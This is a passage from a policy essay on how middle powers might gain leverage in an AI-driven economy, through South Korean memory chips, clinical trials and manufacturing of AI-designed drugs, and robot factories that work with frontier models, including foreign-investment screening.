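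A shortage can weaken a government's position as well as strengthen it. If the South Korean government helped decide who gets scarce chips, every allied government that received too few would have reason to complain. Leaving the decision to Samsung and SK hynix avoids those disputes, but the companies get most of what buyers offer for the chips.

### What could end the boom

Memory makers have a long history of booms followed by losses. A factory takes years to build, so companies that start building during the same shortage may finish at about the same time. Owners have paid most of a factory's costs by the time it opens, so they tend to keep producing even when prices collapse. SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, three years before its record profits.

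Prices have risen so much that an 80% margin gives SK hynix less protection than it seems to. The company's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about 21 trillion won, not far below its revenue of 24 trillion won a year earlier. If prices fell back to their 2025 level and costs did not change, most of its operating profit would disappear. Costs would fall somewhat, however, because they include bonuses that depend on profit.

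Long-term contracts may soften the next downturn. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand*, suggests that the old cycle is giving way, "for now", to a business with contracted sales and limited supply. Because these contracts include price ranges and deposits, walking away from one is more expensive for a customer than cancelling an ordinary order. But a customer that runs out of money may still have to default, and several of the largest buyers depend on the same investors' confidence in AI.

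This risk would grow if the chipmakers helped pay for their customers' expansion. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the industry is discussing such support. A supplier that lends an AI company money to buy its chips could lose the loan and future orders at the same time. These discussions are odd during a shortage, given that Musk was offering to guarantee Samsung's financing. Some buyers have plenty of money and want chips, while others plan more data centres than they can pay for.

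The whole country is exposed too. Electronics, including chips, rose from an average of 7.5% of GDP in 2022–2025 to 20.7% in the first half of 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체' [종합]*. Much of that jump comes from prices and could reverse just as quickly. Park reports calls for new budget rules and a Future Fund that would save some tax revenue from good years for bad ones.

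**New factories.** Samsung and SK hynix plan to spend $590 billion on expansion in South Korea, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix to Invest $590B in South Korea* (Abdullahi, 2026). SK hynix has brought forward the opening of its first clean room in Yongin, south of Seoul, from May 2027 to February 2027. Counterpoint does not expect the industry's main new factories to start production before 2028, and Chey said no company would add meaningful capacity in 2027. He said building quickly was almost the "lifeline" of the country's chip industry. Expansion will lower prices, but if the Korean companies hold back, rivals will supply the customers they turn away. SK hynix is also considering sites in the United States, where the Commerce Department has long pressed for Korean plants.

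In the second quarter, Micron's share of the DRAM market came within one percentage point of SK hynix's, as 钛媒体's *机构：美光DRAM市场份额紧追SK海力士，位列第三* reports. SK hynix widened its lead again in the next quarter. Micron is too small to replace the Korean companies soon, but it gives the US government a domestic supplier to subsidise, whereas no American company could take over from ASML.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is a threat mainly in ordinary memory. Sanjeev Rana, who heads Korea research at the brokerage CLSA, thinks its chips are still too slow and use too much power to compete directly with Korean ones. But he also says that Samsung and SK hynix can meet only 60% of demand, which leaves room for Chinese makers (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to benefit further from AI memory bottleneck*). Apple's Tim Cook has hinted that he wants looser restrictions on Chinese suppliers. A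 phone maker that approves CXMT's chips during the shortage may keep buying them afterwards, much as Samsung kept its new suppliers after Japan's export controls in 2019.

**Helium.** South Korean chipmakers also depend on helium, which they use to carry heat away from wafers during etching because it conducts heat well and does not react with other materials. South Korea produces none and imports it mainly from Qatar and the United States, which separate it from natural gas. Qatar's shipments normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz. When Saudi Arabia and its allies closed their borders with Qatar in 2017, Qatar temporarily shut both of its helium plants, which supplied more than a quarter of the world's helium.

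Liquid helium slowly boils away even in insulated containers, so chipmakers cannot easily store several years' supply. But they can reuse some of it, and they can outbid most other users because helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip that earns an 80% margin. A short interruption would therefore probably raise costs without stopping the factories. The dependence would matter more in a dispute with Washington, because the United States is South Korea's main alternative to Qatar as a supplier.

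### Influence over companies and over Washington

South Korea meets the first of Dylan's three conditions for leverage, at least until the new factories open, because the United States cannot quickly replace suppliers with more than 80% of the HBM market. South Korea also comes close to meeting the second, because refusing a customer costs little during the shortage. A memory maker that turned one American buyer away could sell the same chips to another. Even a ban on all sales to the United States would cost less than in a normal year, although it would still hurt because American companies are such large buyers.

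The third condition is the problem, because South Korea relies on the United States for its defence and its chip factories use American tools. Samsung and SK hynix also make a large part of their memory in China, under rules that Washington can tighten. China has influence too, since it bought more South Korean goods than the United States did in November, $30.6 billion against $26.2 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). An export ban that pleased one of them could lead the other to retaliate.

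The shortage has so far brought South Korea's memory makers large profits and some influence over companies. SK got priority for Nvidia's processors, and customers agreed to pay deposits and make five-year commitments. There is no comparable sign of influence over the US government, which had SK Telecom's access to Claude Mythos withdrawn in June even though SK Telecom's sister company makes half the world's HBM. This is weak evidence of what South Korea could achieve if it tried, because Seoul does not appear to have made memory supplies conditional on model access.

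South Korea may have only a few years to bargain with its memory supply, and the chipmakers' contracts are already narrowing its options. More than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 is committed, so a government that wanted to withhold memory would have to make the company break its agreements, return deposits and perhaps pay damages. Seoul would find it easier to offer something extra, such as a share of the output of new factories, in return for a US promise of access parity. That offer would be worth most before 2028, while buyers are still short of memory.

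## Pharmaceuticals: testing and making the drugs that AI designs

Drug trials test whether a molecule that an AI model has proposed helps patients, so they come after the AI's work, whereas memory chips are an input AI needs before it can produce anything. Medicine is Leicht's first example of a bottleneck in the 80,000 Hours interview. He thinks allies can test and manufacture drugs well, and expects this work to bring a country some income and create "some minimal mutual dependency" with the United States.

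### From molecule to medicine

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, often a protein, that researchers believe drives a disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes how the target behaves, test many versions in cells and animals, and pick one as the preclinical candidate. After more safety tests, the developer asks a regulator for permission to try it in people. Human trials normally have three phases:

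1. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, often healthy volunteers, and measures how the body absorbs and clears the drug.
2. Phase 2 gives the drug to patients, to see whether it works and at what dose.
3. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing drug in hundreds or thousands of patients.

The developer then applies for approval, which in the United States comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The developer also has to show that its factory can make every batch to the same standard.

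ProMarket puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion, most of it for trials and the failures within them. Cancer drugs are especially slow to develop. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years and $670.8 million for the three phases of trials, including failed programmes and the cost of capital. It puts the chance of passing all three phases at under 5%. The two cost figures count different things, but human testing is a major expense in both.

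AI has shortened the work before clinical trials. Insilico Medicine (2026), a drug developer listed in Hong Kong, says it reaches a preclinical candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. It makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. Its best-known drug, rentosertib, entered phase 1 about 30 months after AI identified its target, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that this commonly takes 3 to 6 years.

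Suppose discovery takes four years, and trials and approval take seven. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from eleven years to eight, and the share spent on trials and approval rises from 64% to 88%. Even instant discovery would save only one more year.

AI has also sped up the paperwork. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* collects companies' claims, including Merck's claim that producing a reviewed first draft of a trial report now takes 80 hours instead of 180. All of these figures come from companies that use or sell the tools, and nobody has independently replicated them. A finished report normally takes 83 days after the trial's data are final. Halving that time for each of three phases would save about four months out of seven years.

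### Why better molecules need more trials

A Boston Consulting Group analysis described in ProMarket found that 80–90% of about two dozen AI-designed molecules succeeded in phase 1 trials, compared with about half of drugs in the past. In phase 2, about 40% succeeded, which is normal. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that AI does not yet predict well.

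The sample is small, and the phase 1 advantage may partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites critics who say that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The health-data company IQVIA (2026) also found that AI-enabled programmes succeed in phase 2 about as often as others, and that too few have finished phase 3 to analyse. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports a 2026 count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and eight phase 2.

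This pattern is good for countries that host trials. Suppose 100 molecules enter phase 1 and the success rates for the three phases are 50%, 40% and 60%. Developers then run 50 phase 2 programmes and 20 phase 3 programmes, and get 12 drugs. If AI raises the phase 1 rate to 85% and changes nothing else, they run 85 phase 2 programmes and 34 phase 3 programmes, and get about 20 drugs. Demand for patients and hospitals in these two phases rises by 70%, even before AI increases the number of molecules entering trials.

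If AI also got better at choosing targets, fewer drugs would fail for each one approved, so each approval would take fewer trials. Total demand for trials might still grow, because drug development would become a better investment.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the clearest test so far of using AI both to choose a drug's target and to design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within a few years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it. Insilico's software picked TNIK, a protein that helps drive the scarring, and then generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers and a second in China with comparable safety results.

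The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. It randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that patients could stay on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

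That is a promising gap of about 119 millilitres, but each group had only about 18 people. AJMC, a journal on managed care, gives the placebo group's 95% confidence interval as a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 millilitres, which overlaps with the treated group's interval, so the true benefit could be much smaller. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from the Beijing hospital that led the trial, reports better quality-of-life scores at the highest dose, but AJMC quotes the investigators as calling the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive". The most common side effects were diarrhoea and abnormal liver results, which went away when patients stopped taking the drug.

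In July 2026, Insilico announced a phase 3 trial. It plans to enrol 320 patients in China and treat them for 52 weeks, again with a placebo group. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company is skipping phase 2b, a larger trial that would normally help settle the dose. This saves time but raises the risk of testing the wrong dose for a year.

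The phase 3 trial could not have finished before July 2027, even if every patient had started on the day of the announcement, because researchers cannot use a model to determine in advance how a patient's lungs will be working after a year of treatment. Rentosertib entered phase 1 in 2022, so human testing had already taken about four years when phase 3, the largest trial, began. Getting from target to phase 1 had taken 30 months.

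### Zasocitinib and the failures

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, had the strongest late-stage results of 2026. The American company Nimbus designed it with software from Schrödinger, which relies heavily on physical simulations of how molecules bind as well as machine learning. The trade site World Pharma Today somewhat overstates AI's role when it describes the pill as a drug developed using AI. Takeda bought the drug in 2023 for $4 billion up front.

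Two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients in 21 countries compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. *Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites* (Atta, 2026) reports that after 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 30–32% on apremilast and 11–13% on the placebo. Serious side effects were more common on zasocitinib, at 3%, than on apremilast (1.5%) or the placebo (under 1%).

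A third trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, a newer pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. Skin cleared completely in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib, according to the trial's principal investigator, Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*. The FDA should decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027.

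Deucravacitinib had been on sale since 2022, so researchers already knew that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a proven target, but we can learn little from it about whether AI can find new targets. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will be a better test of that.

Other AI drugs have done worse. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists a drug from the US company Recursion that showed limited efficacy. Two British companies that designed molecules with AI still ran into the ordinary risks of phase 2. Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach would not work well, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its workforce after its lead drug failed.

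### What trial hosts can sell

A drug's effect may take a year to appear, but recruiting patients and getting permission can be much faster in some countries than in others. Insilico's chief executive told the trade magazine GEN that the company ran its phase 2a trial in China because the country has many patients and "extremely efficient" enrolment.

Several middle powers compete on how quickly trials can start. In Australia, a company can start most early trials after getting an ethics committee's approval and notifying the regulator, which does not review the data first. Insilico gave rentosertib to people for the first time in Australia and then ran the phase 1 trial with 78 volunteers in New Zealand. The British government said in 2025 that setting up a trial took over 250 days and promised to cut this to 150 by March 2026. If each of the three phases started 100 days sooner, the eight-year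 total in the example would fall by about ten months, more than twice the saving from faster reports.

Linked health records help researchers recruit patients for trials and follow them afterward. Denmark has given every resident a personal number since 1968, so researchers can connect a person's hospital visits, prescriptions and cause of death over decades. In Britain, a single national health service helped the RECOVERY trial recruit quickly in 2020. The trial enrolled its first Covid-19 patient in March and had over 11,000 by June, when it found that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. A trial for a slow disease could not match that speed, because RECOVERY took place in an emergency and measured deaths within 28 days.

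Faster trials can be worth a great deal to the drug's owner, because a patent lasts 20 years from filing and each month saved usually adds a month of protected sales. Some analysts think zasocitinib could eventually sell $5 billion a year if regulators approve it for other diseases too, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Ten more months of sales at that level would bring in about $4 billion. Most of the gain would go to the drug's owner, while the hospitals get a fee for each patient. Countries that run trials quickly can't raise those fees very far, because sponsors have many other countries to choose from.

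### Owning the drug or the factory

Switzerland, Denmark and Japan are in a better position to keep the profits because they have large drug companies. A company like Takeda can buy a promising molecule from an American start-up, pay for the trials and collect the revenue from sales. If AI makes good molecules plentiful, their price should fall relative to the value of being able to test and sell them, which would favour such companies.

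Drug companies' agreements with AI developers are commercial contracts. The Swiss company Novartis works with Isomorphic Labs, a London company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. In February 2025, they doubled the number of drug programmes to six. The blogger Dubach notes that most payments in such deals depend on success, so the drug company loses little if the molecules fail. Novo Nordisk of Denmark uses Anthropic's Claude to draft trial documents, and says work that took more than ten weeks now takes ten minutes. Neither arrangement includes a government promise of access to frontier models.

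Britain has come closer to such a promise. In December 2025, its government signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind that offers British scientists priority access to some of the company's scientific models. The memorandum is not binding, and Britain did not offer clinical trials or patient records in exchange.

Different countries lead in manufacturing. Medicines and related products made up about 45% of Ireland's goods exports in 2024, but American companies own many of the plants and decide what is made there. Ireland gets wages and a lot of corporate tax. India supplies about a fifth of the world's generic medicines by volume, at low prices, and buys most of its imported active ingredients from China. In South Korea, Samsung Biologics has one of the world's largest contract manufacturing sites for biologics, which are drugs grown in living cells.

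Biologics plants are harder to replace than plants for ordinary pills. They need large steel tanks of living cells, and small changes in the process can alter the drug. Moving production of an approved biologic to another plant can take years, because the owner has to show regulators that the product is the same. Rentosertib and zasocitinib, by contrast, are ordinary chemical compounds that many factories could make. South Korea would therefore benefit more from AI that designs antibodies and other biologics than from AI that designs compounds like these.

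### Tariffs and pricing deals

The United States is by far the most profitable market for new drugs, and the Trump administration has used this to win concessions from countries and companies. In September 2025, Trump announced a 100% tariff on patented medicines from companies that were not building plants in the United States. The European Union, Japan and Switzerland negotiated a 15% cap on drug tariffs as part of wider trade deals that year.

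Companies made their own deals, starting with Pfizer. By the end of 2025, AstraZeneca, Novo Nordisk, Novartis and others had followed. They agreed to lower some American prices towards those in other rich countries and to invest in the United States, in return for three years of relief from the tariffs. In December, Samsung Biologics agreed to buy a plant in Maryland from the British company GSK, which will let it make drugs in the United States that aren't subject to the tariffs.

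Britain's deal, also in December, shows the imbalance most clearly. The United States promised to exempt British medicines from the tariffs for at least three years. In return, Britain agreed that its health service would pay about 25% more for new medicines. Britain has well-regarded hospitals and scientists, and two of the world's largest drug companies, yet it had to pay to keep its position in the American market.

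These deals could reduce what middle powers earn from AI-designed drugs. If more production moves to the United States, the jobs and some of the tax revenue will move too. A company that must charge similar prices everywhere may also delay launching a drug in a country that insists on paying less, even if that country's hospitals helped test it.

### Whether anyone could withhold trials or medicines

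Hosting trials does not meet the first condition for leverage, because sponsors can usually replace a host country. Takeda tested zasocitinib in 21 countries. If one had refused to take part, Takeda could have recruited more patients in the others, with some delay. Moving a trial is harder once it has begun, but a government that stopped one would first harm its own citizens, who might lose a treatment that was working.

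China adds to the competition. Since 2018, companies there have been able to start a trial if the regulator does not object within 60 working days, and in 2025 China cut this to 30 for some innovative drugs. But a fast trial in China does not guarantee approval in the United States. In 2022, FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 that sintilimab, a cancer drug tested only in China, needed further trials, and the FDA then refused to approve it. The investigators of rentosertib's phase 2a trial also called for larger trials with varied patients "from around the globe".

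Other countries have reason to expect business from this preference, especially if Washington grows warier of relying on China. The Biosecure Act, a US law from December 2025, restricts federal contracts with companies that use certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. South Korean, Indian and European manufacturers should win some of the orders those suppliers lose. But this business would depend on American rules, which Washington can change.

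Cutting off a finished medicine could hurt the United States far more than refusing a clinical trial, particularly if one foreign plant makes most of the supply. It would also hurt patients who have no say in the dispute. Governments routinely exempt medicines from economic sanctions for this reason, and a government that broke with this practice would lose sympathy among its allies and probably its own voters. American officials would therefore have good reason to doubt a threat to cut off supply.

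India's experience in 2020 suggests that even a leading producer might give way quickly in such a dispute. Early in the pandemic, India banned exports of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump was promoting as a treatment for Covid-19. It wanted to protect its own supply and asked for nothing in return. On 6 April, Trump said there might be retaliation if India did not release the drug, and India relaxed the ban the next day. The RECOVERY trial later found that the drug did not help patients in hospital with Covid-19.

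Health records may be better to bargain with, because a government can withhold new data without depriving anyone of treatment. No competitor can quickly recreate fifty years of Danish hospital records, and AI developers could use them to get better at choosing drug targets, their weakest area in drug design. But a developer that obtains a copy has little reason to keep its side of the bargain. Denmark would do better to keep the records on its own computers, let approved models analyse them there, and renew permission each year in return for continued access to the models. It would also need its citizens to accept their medical histories being part of a trade deal.

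## Robotics and factories that work with frontier models

Leicht's main industrial example is a robot factory that works with a US frontier model. The model suggests improvements, the factory tries them, and the results help the model suggest better ones. This can happen quickly because a factory may find out within days whether a new way of making a part works, whereas a drug trial can take a year to show whether a molecule helps patients. Leicht argues that if few factories can work this way, their owners will earn a lot from it.

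### How the loop works

Leicht outlined the process in the 80,000 Hours interview. In a plant that makes gearboxes for robot joints, it might go like this:

1. The model studies the plant's records and proposes a change, such as grinding the gear teeth more slowly.
2. The plant makes the change quickly because it is modular, so staff can reprogram or move one machine without stopping the others.
3. Sensors record the shape of the teeth, the heat, the noise and the time each gear takes.
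4. The measurements go back to the model, which uses them to refine the change or propose another.

Leicht thinks building a factory that can work with frontier models is almost as hard as building the models. This overstates the expense of most plants, which cost far less than developing a frontier model. But he may be right that few companies have the necessary machines, sensors and staff in one place.

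How fast the loop learns depends heavily on the sensors, so an old plant with few of them would learn slowly even with the best model. If the plant only records whether each gearbox passes inspection, and a change cuts failures from 2% to 1.5%, the plant needs about 10,800 gearboxes made with the change and 10,800 made without it for an 80% chance of confirming the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At 1,000 gearboxes a day, that takes three weeks. If sensors measure the error in each tooth, and the change shifts the average error by half a standard deviation, the plant needs only about 63 of each, which takes a few hours.

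### What a plant needs

Leicht's requirements include workers who can adjust production whenever the model generates a new idea, and who can recognise when an idea is dangerous or would ruin an expensive machine.

The plant must be free to share its data, and Leicht warns countries against regulations that would prevent this. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives a company that uses a connected machine the right to the machine's data, and the machine's maker needs a contract to use that data itself. Cameras on a production line also film workers, so privacy law applies. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, has to agree before an employer installs equipment that can monitor them.

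The loop needs computing at two speeds. A robot arm corrects its movement every few milliseconds, so the computer controlling it has to be in the plant. A model planning the next experiment can take minutes, and a signal crosses the Atlantic and back in about a tenth of a second, so the factory doesn't need a frontier data centre nearby for speed. The factory also has to filter its data, because 100 cameras sending 10 megabits a second each would produce about 11 terabytes a day.

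A plant that works with a frontier model also needs the model to stay available. One that relied on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would have had to keep its last settings for almost three weeks or switch to another model.

### Results so far

One of the clearest demonstrations of the loop is a laboratory experiment that OpenAI and the US company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026. GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a protein without living cells, Ginkgo's robots tested about 36,000 of them over six rounds, and the results of each round went back to the model. The companies, which both sell the technology involved, said the cost of the protein fell by 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram. The task suited the technology unusually well because robots can test hundreds of small liquid samples at once. A gearbox plant could not test changes at that rate because it cannot run hundreds of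 production lines side by side.

Siemens says its electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany, raised labour productivity by 69% and cut energy use by 42% over four years, with more than 100 AI applications. Those figures date from 2024 and include the effect of other improvements to the plant. Most of the applications were specialised tools rather than frontier models.

A company that supplies robots to a factory can use data from their work there to improve them. In 2025, the US company Figure had its humanoid robots load sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure says they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation. BMW got some help on its production line, and Figure also learned how to build a better robot. The forearm broke down more often than any other component, so Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot.

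AI may also speed up design much more than production. Prometheus, an industrial AI start-up led by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, makes tools for engineers. *Such A Funny Idea* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports Bezos's claim that the tools designed analog chips and radios in 12 hours, work he says would occupy 10 to 20 people for months. A chip factory still needs weeks or months to make the first samples. If design takes four months and making and testing samples takes another three, instant design would shorten the first round from seven months to three, but every later round would still take three.

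### Who makes the parts of a robot

The hardest mechanical part of a robot arm to make is often the reducer, a compact set of gears in each joint that converts the electric motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong rotation the joint needs. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 turns 3,000 revolutions a minute into 30 and multiplies the turning force almost a hundredfold. It must also have almost no play, because if the shoulder is loose by a hundredth of a degree, a hand 1.5 metres away can be off by a quarter of a millimetre.

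| Part | Some leading suppliers |
|---|---|
| Reducers | Nabtesco, Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan); Leaderdrive (China) |
| Motors and drives | Yaskawa, Mitsubishi Electric (Japan); Siemens (Germany); Maxon (Switzerland); Inovance (China) |
| Sensors | Keyence (Japan); Sick (Germany) |
| Complete arms | Fanuc, Yaskawa (Japan); Kuka (Germany, Chinese-owned); Stäubli (Switzerland); Doosan Robotics (South Korea); Estun (China) |
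| Control software | Siemens, Beckhoff (Germany); Fanuc (Japan) |

Japan is strongest in reducers. The Japanese company Nabtesco says it has about 60% of the world market for the type used in larger robot joints. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, said in 2022 that Japan supplied 45% of the world's industrial robots, a share that has probably fallen since.

China has gained the most. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54% of the world total, and Chinese makers supplied 57% of them, according to IntelliNews' *China installs more industrial robots than rest of world combined*. Their share of the Chinese market had been about 28% over the previous decade. Chinese makers therefore sold about 168,000 robots at home alone, or 31% of all robots installed worldwide.

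South Korea matters more as a user of robots than as a supplier of their parts. It has 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 449 in Germany, 446 in Japan and 166 in China (Hernández Dalas, *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR*, 2026). China's figure is low because it has around 120 million manufacturing workers. It has roughly 2 million robots, about 4.5 times as many as Japan (IFR, *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, 2026). South Korean factories could generate a lot of data about working with robots, and Hyundai also owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics.

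Japanese and German robot makers depend on China for the rare-earth magnets in their motors and as their largest market. China restricted exports of these magnets in 2025, and Elon Musk said at the time that the restrictions had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot. Foreign makers still sold about 127,000 robots in China in 2024, more than three times as many as all makers sold in the United States in 2025.

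### Critical uses and Chinese volume

Brookings concludes that middle powers would lose to China on scale or price. It advises them to focus on settings where buyers care who controls the machine and which country's laws apply to its maker. Its examples include hospitals, power grids, water systems, railways, ports and the maintenance of military equipment. A regulator or insurer may reject a Chinese controller in a water plant, however cheap it is.

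The advice makes sense for control systems and software, where one security failure can cost far more than the product. Japan has begun to organise for this kind of work through Noetra, a venture with 44 investors that is building models for robots and other machines. Honda and Sony are among the companies taking part in its research.

It is less convincing as a plan for a whole robot industry, because most robots work in ordinary factories. The car industry alone took 13,500 of the 38,000 robots installed in the United States in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). If a robot costs €100 million to develop, a company that sells 5,000 has to recover €20,000 on each, compared with €2,000 for a company that sells 50,000. Hospitals and water companies might pay the extra €18,000 per robot, but a carmaker buying hundreds of arms probably would not.

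Small volumes also slow the loop. In the gearbox example, a plant that makes 20,000 a day could confirm the fall in failures in about a day instead of three weeks. A Chinese manufacturer with a slightly worse model could therefore improve its product faster than a Japanese rival that has a better model but serves a small niche. Better sensors or pooling data from several plants would reduce this advantage.

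The United States could help Japanese and European robot makers by keeping Chinese robots out of its factories. But even if they supplied every robot the United States installed in a year like 2025, those sales would replace less than a third of what foreign makers sold in China in 2024. So Japanese and European makers have good reason to seek critical customers while keeping ordinary ones for as long as they can.

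### Selling before the value is clear

A country can also lose its position in robotics if a factory owner sells the factory before understanding what it could be worth with AI. Leicht calls this kind of ignorance the awareness gap.

Leicht first set out the idea in *The Awareness Gap*, an essay about access to chips and models. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips, and he was puzzled that leaders in the restricted countries hardly reacted. He compared negotiating with them to selling Nvidia shares in 2015 to people who had no idea what they would be worth. In the case of factories, the middle powers own the asset whose future value is poorly understood.

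The price of a factory depends on how likely its owner thinks an AI boom is. Suppose a factory is worth €300 million today and would be worth €5 billion in a boom. An owner who puts the chance of a boom at 5% values it at €535 million and should accept an offer of €1 billion. The owner should refuse that offer only if they think the chance is above about 15%. A buyer who puts the chance at 40% values the factory at almost €2.2 billion.

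Factory owners may have good reasons to sell now, although Leicht says they "obviously" should not. The buyer could be wrong about AI, and a family with all its money in one factory may sensibly prefer a guaranteed billion to uncertain future profits. The country has more to lose than the family, because the family keeps the sale price while future profits and control of the plant go abroad.

#### What is known about Prometheus

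Leicht gives Prometheus as his example of such a buyer. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Prometheus was raising tens of billions of dollars to buy businesses disrupted by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos' Project Prometheus Seeks Billions to Reinvent Industrial Giants With AI*. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that Bezos was in talks about a $100 billion fund for buying manufacturers and had met investors in the Middle East and Singapore, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026). The fund would look at semiconductors, aerospace and defence, according to Chen's *Amazon founder reportedly eyeing US$100B AI fund to transform manufacturing*. Axios' *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI* (2026) notes that only SoftBank's Vision Fund had ever raised close to $100 billion.

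Prometheus has confirmed much less. In June it announced $12 billion in new funding at a $41 billion valuation and said it had about 150 employees. Bezos and his co-founder, Vik Bajaj, declined to discuss the larger fund, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). They did acknowledge that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" for training a model. Companies the fund buys would reportedly supply some of this data.

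None of these reports names a manufacturer that Prometheus or the fund has bought, so Leicht's description of Prometheus buying up industrial capacity is a forecast. Prometheus also gets data and staff in ways that a government watching only for takeovers would miss. *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Prometheus already uses test results from manufacturers it would not name, and that some of its data comes from working with companies to improve their processes. *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion for AI-Focused Manufacturing Fund* (Transport Topics) reports that it has also recruited AI staff in Zurich and London.

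#### Earlier sales

| Business | Buyer | Agreed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (UK) | Google (US) | 2014 | Over $500 million |
| Kuka (Germany) | Midea (China) | 2016 | About €4.5 billion |
| Grohmann Engineering (Germany) | Tesla (US) | 2016 | About $135 million |
| ABB's robot business (Switzerland) | SoftBank (Japan) | 2025 | About $5.4 billion |

Chatham House calls the sale of DeepMind to Google a major strategic loss for Britain. DeepMind is now central to Google's AI work, and the sale price looks tiny in hindsight. But DeepMind stayed in London, and it might never have achieved as much without Google's money and computers.

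Grohmann's sale to Tesla is closer to what Leicht fears. Grohmann had built automated production lines for carmakers including BMW and Daimler, but Tesla had it drop its other customers and work only on Tesla's factories. The jobs stayed in Germany, but German carmakers lost a supplier to an American competitor.

Kuka's shareholders did well by selling early. In 2016, Midea offered €115 a share, 36% above the market price. When it bought out the few remaining shareholders in 2022, it paid €80.77 a share. Kuka may become worth far more as AI improves, but an owner who refused the 2016 offer for that reason would still have been worse off six years later.

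ABB is selling its robot business to SoftBank, a company based in another middle power, Japan. SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's largest investors, so the sale could connect the robots to a frontier developer more closely than ABB would have. It could also make decisions about the robots depend on how OpenAI is doing.

### Screening foreign buyers

Leicht thinks governments should "definitely" screen foreign investment in such companies, and Chatham House wants them to have the power to block purchases of strategic AI-related assets. Many governments already have some form of this power. Since 2020, EU governments have shared information about foreign takeovers with each other and with the European Commission. The Commission can give an opinion, but the national government decides. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed that every member state must screen investment in certain fields, including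 military goods, semiconductors and some AI.

Germany tightened its rules after the sale of Kuka, and Japan's are stricter in several respects:

| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Investors covered | Mainly those from outside the EU and its closest trading partners | All foreign investors, with exemptions for passive ones |
| Stake that can trigger a review | 10%, 20% or 25%, depending on the industry | 1% of a listed company in a designated industry |
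| Ordinary industrial robots | No duty to notify, but the ministry can review a stake of 25% or more | A designated industry since 2023 |
| Time | Two months for a first look, then four or more for a full review | 30 days, which the government can extend to five months |

Germany's list of technologies with a duty to notify includes robots only if they are made for special conditions, such as handling explosives or working deep under water. A company like Kuka would come under the general rule.

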